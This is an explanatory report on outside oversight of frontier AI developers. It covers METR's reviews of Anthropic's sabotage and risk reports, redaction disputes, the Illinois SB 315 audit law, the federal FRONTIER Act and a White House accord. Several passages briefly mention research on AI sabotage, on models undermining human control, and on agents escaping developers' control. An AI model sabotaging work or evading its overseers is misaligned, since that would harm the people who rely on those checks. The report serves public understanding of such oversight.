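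An auditor who looked only for false statements might have approved Anthropic's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", because 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could take it to mean 1.3 or 1.9, and would not learn that the company thought the figure might be above two. The wording was probably a material misstatement for anyone watching for the early warning threshold, but whether it was for other readers depends on what they needed the figure for.

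### The acceleration assessment

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR chose the methods and reached its own conclusions instead of responding to a section that Anthropic had written. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

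The access was deeper than in any of the earlier reviews, and Brinsa reports that it exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

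| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method matters at least as much, and Brinsa notes that METR found most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, so the headline figure of two does not by itself contradict what Anthropic published in August.

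AP (2026) left out some of these qualifications when it summarised the finding, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, kept the range of estimates and warned that the result may not apply to complex real-world work.

### More access, more redaction

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for the acceleration assessment. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list in general terms which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

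Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of METR's October review, but it removed nothing. The written terms for the November documents gave METR stronger rights. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had an explicit right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic redacted far more under these terms, probably because METR had seen far more sensitive information. A review can therefore have no redactions simply because the reviewer saw little sensitive information.

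Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that publishing the redacted evidence would reveal business secrets and could help rival developers speed up. The second argument has some force, since anyone worried about the pace of AI should hesitate to publish information that could increase it. Withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material fits either reason.

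Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can keep a client's invoices confidential because other accountants would add them up in the same way, but METR's reviewers exercise judgement on questions where experts differ, so other experts need to see the evidence too.

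In its November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. A second reviewer with the same access could at least show whether the conclusion depends on the reviewer. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with more. But each additional reviewer also gives attackers another place to look for sensitive information. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

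### What Anthropic changed

The reviews have led Anthropic to change its reports. The company corrected the pilot report before publication, shared a revised Opus 4.6 report during the review, and planned changes to the February risk report after METR found its argument inadequate. METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the models' written reasoning, and was encouraged by the steps the company suggested for future models.

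The prospect of outside scrutiny also had an effect, because Anthropic had to collect its evidence properly for METR to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company found its fourth break-in while gathering these records. METR had not yet found anything.

Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had legal reasons to be careful about what it told investors.

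It is harder to show that the reviews made any model safer. All five reviews covered models already in use, so none could have informed the decision to start using them. By the time METR published its last two reviews of the August report, it had already summarised its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A late review can still improve the next report, but it does little to help a customer choose a model today.

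### What METR did not review

METR reviewed both sabotage reports as a whole, but only individual sections of the two broader risk reports. Its list of publications contains no review of the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the August report disclosed a serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap itself, and revised its earlier assessment of the risk.

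The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report. METR's critical review of that report could not have been expected to find it, because METR was examining the argument about automated research. Someone who had heard only that METR had reviewed the report might have assumed that the review would find the gap.

METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent throughout. METR could ask for evidence but could not compel the company to produce it, and the early reviews relied heavily on Anthropic's written answers. The published record contains no sign that Anthropic deceived METR, but the reviews could not have ruled it out.

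### Other developers

As of November 5, 2026, METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes no comparable review of another developer's report. The closest is its October 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR made recommendations and described how OpenAI followed up on them, but it reviewed a set of experiments, not a full account of the model's risks.

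METR's other work with OpenAI consists mainly of tests. Before the release of GPT-5, for example, METR tested the model and had OpenAI confirm a list of assumptions, similar to the list METR later used with Anthropic. Lucas Sato of METR said that the published evaluation left out details of that list, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers cannot judge from such a test whether the rest of OpenAI's system card is fair.

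In early 2026 METR also assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is METR's own analysis, so it did not check what the four companies had published about themselves. METR put all four through the same exercise, which a review of a single company's report cannot do. But participants could withdraw silently, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and left.

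## Illinois: the first law to require an annual audit

METR can review Anthropic's reports only as long as Anthropic agrees. From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers in California and New York had proposed similar audit requirements, but none became law.

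### Audit clauses that failed elsewhere

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2026. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the auditor would have had to check compliance with that rule. This is close to an adequacy assessment, because an auditor can't decide whether a risk is unreasonable just by comparing a company's conduct with the company's own framework.

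Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure. Opponents had focused on a provision that would have held large developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom objected to audits.

California tried again with SB 53. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that new amendments added third-party assessments, following the expert report Newsom had requested after his veto. The bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement shortly before the final vote in September 2025. Transformer gives no official reason, but reports that companies were complaining, mostly in private, about needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and conflicting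 state laws. Their lobbying may explain the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act disagree about when lawmakers removed the audit requirement. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. The law firm Willkie's summary of the same bill, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), mentions a yearly review of the developer's safety protocol but no outside audit, so lawmakers may have removed the requirement before the vote. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames the removal on months of negotiations marked by "heavy industry influence".

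The amended New York act only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a company can satisfy that rule with either rigorous evaluators or consultants who tick boxes. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would add an annual outside check, which would also cover whether the developer's redactions are lawful.

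### Supporters and opponents in Illinois

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, began with a broader bill, *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which combined outside audits with rules to protect children who use chatbots. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that she moved to SB 315 after closed-door talks had identified "recommendations and red lines". Anthropic, which had supported a stricter House bill that included child protection, also supported SB 315.

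OpenAI also backed SB 315, a year after lobbying against SB 53. It told Moore that, without federal rules, matching laws in Illinois, California and New York would help create a national approach. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism". The audit clause made the three laws less alike, so OpenAI accepted somewhat less uniformity than it wanted.

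The non-profit Secure AI Project campaigned for the audit requirement. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

Most of the organised opposition came from trade associations, including NetChoice, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They argued mainly that nobody was ready to carry out such audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so few startups will have to pay for an audit soon. Kudon made the fair reply that the threshold would catch more companies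 as the industry grows, but companies with that much revenue can afford lawyers.

The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, made the better objection that he could find nothing in the first draft to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor.

### What changed in May 2026

Curran was right about the first version of the audit clause, which Edly-Allen filed on May 11 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). On May 19, she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that rewrote the clause, and that version became law.

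| | May 11 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty begins | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Standard for the work | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No financial interests between the two, no result-dependent fees |
| Limits on handling evidence | None stated | Developer may impose security protocols |
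| Failures the auditor reports | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| State officials' access to the report | Full, except where federal law requires redactions | The developer may make the same redactions as for the public |
| Federal rules that can replace the Illinois ones | No audit necessary | Must include an equivalent audit |

The rewrite made the auditor more credible but gave the state less information. Under the first draft, officials could have asked for a nearly complete audit report. They can now ask only for a version from which the developer has removed trade secrets and other protected material. The auditor also decides which failures are large enough to report, and will probably leave out minor ones such as a deadline missed by two days.

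Schweikert reports that the amendments followed requests and recommendations from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, but doesn't say who asked for each change. Anthropic has an obvious interest in confidentiality, but it is unclear whether it asked for the limits on officials' access.

Another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed by Edly-Allen and dated May 21, deleted sentences on who counts as the developer when an unrelated company modifies a frontier model. Without those sentences, it is easier to dispute how the bill applies to companies that build on someone else's model, which was another of Kudon's concerns.

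The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 that day, and the House later approved it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

### Who must hire an auditor, and who qualifies

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. A company that first crosses them after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later. It requires transparency reports with the same contents as California's, except that large developers must also provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

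An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm without such staff could therefore qualify through its contractors. The act does not expressly require those experts to work on the audit, but the auditor must list everyone who worked on it, so readers could see whether the experts took part.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so an auditing firm will have to work out whether, for example, Alphabet shares in its staff pension fund would disqualify it from auditing Google. The free tokens that METR gets from AI companies would raise a similar question.

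The developer may pay the auditor as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The act does not expressly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services, and it does not limit how many years the same firm may serve.

### What the auditor sees and reports

The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. This improves on California's law, which gives no outsider a routine right to read the unredacted versions.

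To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may still require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict taking notes and making or keeping copies. Some of these limits are sensible when the evidence describes how to get past a bioweapon safeguard. But accountants normally keep working papers detailed enough for another professional to follow what they did. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes would struggle to meet that standard, or to defend a critical finding months later. The act also does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or try a model. METR has relied on such interviews to test a company's written account.

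The auditor's report must have seven parts:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the relevant section of the act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
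- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must also explain its redactions, as in California, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

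The redactions come after the auditor has signed, so the auditor doesn't have to approve them. The act also doesn't require the auditor to write the summary that most people will read. A developer could use the summary to emphasise the good findings, though it would risk a penalty if it misled readers about its compliance.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the act by skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework. An audit that finds a developer didn't follow the framework could give the attorney general evidence for a case. The act doesn't penalize auditors for poor work or create an auditor licence that the state could revoke.

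### What the audit covers

*Show Your Work* describes the audit as a modest check on whether a developer complies with its own framework, not on whether its safeguards are adequate. This is mostly right. A developer could pass the audit by following a lax framework.

But the audit covers all of Section 10, which not only requires developers to follow a framework but also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As in California's law, there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who took this ban seriously would have to compare the claims in a system card with the company's evidence. Such an auditor should question wording like Anthropic's public statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", when its private central estimate was just below two. Auditing compliance with this ban could do more to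 make transparency reports reliable than any other part of the law.

The act doesn't specify how many statements the auditor must check, or whether the audit should provide reasonable or limited assurance. A cautious firm might check a handful of statements and describe its method accurately. Readers of the published report would know the check was shallow, but the developer would still have met its duty to hire an auditor.

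The assessment of internal controls could also reveal failures that a reader of the public reports would miss. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations. An auditor would have had a good chance of finding that gap by testing whether promised filters ran on every channel, but not by only reading the company's policies.

The audit is narrower than Levi and colleagues' summary, which describes it as covering the developer's obligations under the act. It does not cover the duties to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections. An auditor can still check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its framework, but does not have to check whether it reported an incident to the state within the required 72 hours.

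An audit can find little if the developer's framework is vague. *Show Your Work* gives the example of a company promising that it "may" ask outside experts for input, which it cannot fail to honor. An auditor would have more to do in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards the framework required. The auditor would have to choose an interpretation or explain why it could not, and its published report might settle a dispute that the company otherwise settles for itself. However, the act does not require developers to write clearer promises, and fear of a bad audit could lead them to be more vague.

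### An auditor the company chooses, after the event

The developer chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The ban on result-dependent fees prevents a company from offering a bonus for a clean opinion, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Pollution audits provide experimental evidence that this arrangement can distort what auditors report. Illinois could have reduced the problem by assigning auditors or paying them from a common fund. It already charges large developers fees to administer the act, so it has a way to collect the money.

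The law requires some disclosures that make it riskier for an auditor to be lenient. The auditor must state its conflicts of interest and its method in the report, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. If a developer replaces an auditor that criticized it, anyone comparing two years' reports may notice the new name, but the act does not require the developer to explain the change.

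The audit also comes too late for many readers. Suppose a developer releases a model and its system card in February 2028, hires an auditor in October and receives the audit report in January 2029. The developer could lawfully wait until February to publish, a year after customers began to use the model. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the delay could be longer. A developer that expects an audit may write a more careful system card, but readers still get the card before it has been audited.

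### Do suitable auditing standards exist?

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the audit requirement impossible to meet. It argues that there are no recognised standards for auditing the safety of frontier models, no certified auditors and no agreed method, yet companies face penalties if they cannot produce an audit. TechNet also warned that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

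In its testimony, NetChoice objected to two provisions that were not in the text of SB 315 the Senate had passed: a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of risks to children. Its point about standards does apply to the bill.

In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the professional rules for auditing company accounts. They cover matters such as independence, planning and the evidence an auditor needs. An AI auditor could use many of these rules, and accountants already examine security controls for SOC 2 reports. But the rules don't cover how hard a tester should try to defeat a model's safeguards, or when a safety test is good enough to support a claim about catastrophic risk.

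Auditors can check compliance with many of the duties in Section 10 without new science. For example, they can use dated records to establish whether a developer published its framework, reviewed it within a year and ran the tests it promised. *Show Your Work* therefore argues that the objection is weak, and adds that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare.

The word "substantially" is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer promises 40 tests in its framework and runs 38, skipping one on spelling errors and one on bioweapons. One auditor might call this substantial compliance because the developer ran 95% of the tests, while another might disagree because one of the skipped tests covers bioweapons. Without a shared rule, two developers could receive the same clean opinion for very different conduct.

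Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said lawmakers had researched whether capable auditors existed. He told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. The specialists have more experience with models, while the accounting firms have more experience with formal audits. The competence rule seems to call for both kinds of experience, and no one had combined them under this law by December 2026.

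More guidance may arrive before the first audits. *Show Your Work* suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding advice on what counts as an adequate audit. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills that set the country's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Illinois auditors might borrow from those standards, although SB 315 does not require them to.

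Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before annual audits become mandatory. A developer could learn from the trial whether its framework is precise enough to audit while there is still time to rewrite it. If the developer published the method and results, other auditors would have an example to copy or criticise.

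## Licensed auditors and voluntary pledges in the United States

Illinois lets each developer choose its auditor, and no official approves the firm beforehand or can bar it after poor work. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to use federally licensed organisations. The Trump administration has so far relied on promises. Six companies have told the White House they will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

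### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new or substantially modified model, incident reports within 72 hours |
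| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Published framework, annual compliance audit, confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

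Companies in the upper tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

The spending test covers well-funded companies that have sold little. A developer that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would need a federal audit but not the Illinois one, which applies above $500 million in yearly revenue. However, a developer must meet both financial tests to count as large, so one that spent $20 billion and earned less than $50 million would need no audit.

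Under the bill, officials could raise the computing thresholds but not lower them. They would have to consider improvements in efficiency, which let companies train equally capable models with less computing power. Such improvements are usually a reason to lower a threshold, so the law could gradually cover fewer dangerous models.

### An annual audit without a licence

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The developer picks and pays the auditor, under much the same rules on competence, conflicts of interest, confidentiality and publication. This auditor would not need a federal licence.

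Federal auditors would have an express right of access to staff and systems, which Illinois auditors lack. But they would only have to check whether the developer followed its framework, while Illinois audits also cover the state's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would ban knowingly inaccurate statements in reports on new models, but wouldn't require auditors to check compliance with that ban. For readers of transparency reports, the bill's most serious weakness is that a developer could misstate a test result in a system card and still pass its audit, unless its framework required accurate reporting.

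The bill does more than Illinois to prevent lax frameworks. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would then review those requirements every year. If the requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer pass an audit by keeping promises that committed it to little.

A developer that broke its framework could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A 90-day lapse could cost $90 million, far more than the Illinois maximum for a single violation.

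It is unclear how much of the audit report the government would see. One clause gives officials access to a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication they redact, which seems to include the audit report.

### What the licensed organisations would assess

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, both for models the company releases and for those it uses only internally.

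The verifier would choose its reporting schedule, with at least one report every six months, and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, Anthropic saw the text before anyone outside did. The bill doesn't stop a verifier from discussing a draft with the developer, but the developer would have no formal right to ask for changes before the government received the report.

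The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days of receiving it. If a state or federal attorney general thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would have to review them. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also see the full report on request.

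Two other provisions address weaknesses in the voluntary reviews. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplemental report, so readers would be less likely to rely on an assessment of a system the company has since changed. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which would help show whether the conclusion depended on who did the work.

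Safeguards receive a favourable finding if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a verifier might value a model's expected benefits at $50 billion and fear a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were 1%, for an expected loss of $20 billion, but fail if it were 3%, for an expected loss of $60 billion. Honest experts could easily differ by a factor of three on such a small probability, and the bill doesn't specify how to value deaths or whose benefits count. The Under Secretary could narrow the disagreement by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

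A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill leaves the rules on when corrective action is compulsory to later regulations. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

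### Licences, conflicts of interest and lawsuits

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its methods, the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would disclose their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules.

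The bill expressly bans paying the annual auditor a fee that depends on the audit's result. It has no such express ban for the licensed verifier, so the regulations would need to add one. The bill also does not limit how long a developer can keep the same verifier.

The main punishment for poor work would be the loss of the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a verifier lost its independence, departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or used obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model that the verifier had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

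This rule gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, since a false reassurance could end their business. It could also encourage them to report too many. A verifier that listed every conceivable problem could defend itself better after a disaster, but readers would struggle to pick out the serious ones, and careful developers would get bad reports along with careless ones.

Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier. The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had deliberately lied. Some protection is understandable, because few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could expose them to claims for many times what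 they are worth. But protecting verifiers from claims over mistakes doesn't require immunity for deliberate lies about risks to property.

### Whether there would be enough verifiers

Developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation able to take on a client. This partly answers the complaint that no qualified auditors exist, because developers would not have to hire one until one was available. But if the Under Secretary never licensed any organisation, the assessments would never begin.

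The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year. It would count the licensed organisations, judge whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any assessment had taken place.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace. The market would have very few customers, because the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to co-sponsor Scott Franklin in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A verifier that lost one of them might lose much of its income, so competition could favour lenient verifiers unless the threat of losing a licence was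 strong enough to prevent it.

California's governor signed two bills on third-party AI audits in September 2026, after lawmakers considered standards for the audits in SB 813 and a registry of auditors in AB 1405. A registry helps customers find auditors. Licensing is stricter, because an official has to judge an auditor's methods in advance and can later withdraw permission to work.

### State laws and the June draft

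The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would therefore displace much of the California and New York laws and Illinois's audit requirement. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, such as those California's attorney general used to sue OpenAI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations of the federal act.

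The bill does not delay this override, but it gives developers up to a year to publish a federal framework. If states lost the power to enforce their own framework rules on the day of enactment, large developers could go months with no legal duty to publish or follow a framework.

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes FRONTIER as the core of the draft's provisions on frontier oversight, introduced seven weeks later. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft required audits twice a year. FRONTIER, the July bill, keeps that schedule only for the very large developers' assessments and makes the compliance audit annual.

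Under the discussion draft, licensed verifiers would have checked both compliance and adequacy at every developer with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the July bill, a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue would fall below the top tier, so nobody would have to assess whether its framework was adequate.

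The June draft would also have blocked any state law specifically aimed at AI model development, but only for three years. The July version would override state laws on fewer subjects, but the override has no expiry date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower override and the "strong auditing provisions".

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have protected employees from retaliation. The omission could also weaken the audits, since an auditor's right to interview staff is less useful if the staff fear for their jobs. State protections such as California's seem to fall outside the three areas, so employees in those states could probably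 still rely on them.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The House referred HB9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

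Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, the same day that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections.

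Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared these plans with the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff of California. None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the July version of FRONTIER. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, so the federal plan with licensed verifiers no longer has its original Republican sponsor.

The two rival proposals differ in who would examine the models. MONITOR, like FRONTIER, would use independent verification organisations, but it would also require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Developers could then not choose a sympathetic examiner, but the government would need an office with enough skilled staff. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE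 AI the strongest of the three, but see its timetable as its biggest problem because most measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI supports at least one kind of federal audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the company's June 2 plan for federal law. OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then override the states. It also wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

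Because SB 315 requires an annual compliance audit, OpenAI's plan implies support for a national audit requirement, but not for licensed verifiers or adequacy assessments, which SB 315 does not require. A single federal law would also benefit OpenAI by sparing it from following different rules in each state.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the one-page pact as deliberately light-touch and as a formal endorsement of self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

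The accord's four commitments had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI and sets out the deadlines:

| Commitment | By December 31, 2026 | By January 31, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | Form a team to monitor model safety | |
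| Outside oversight | Hire an external auditor | |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Board oversight | | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain date, but Stan notes that they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive the report in 2028.

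The published commitments also don't specify what the auditor will examine. One company might have its whole case for low risk reviewed, while another might pay an accounting firm to check its password rules. The September accord referred to outside evaluators and the December timetable referred to an auditor, which can be very different jobs. Anthropic already works with METR and two other evaluators, so it may be able to meet the deadline without hiring anyone new.

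The audits also have no common standard. The companies will write their own minimum standards for technical controls a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor hired in December may have little to measure the companies against at first. The timetable doesn't require anything to be published, so customers may learn that all six companies have auditors without learning what the auditors found.

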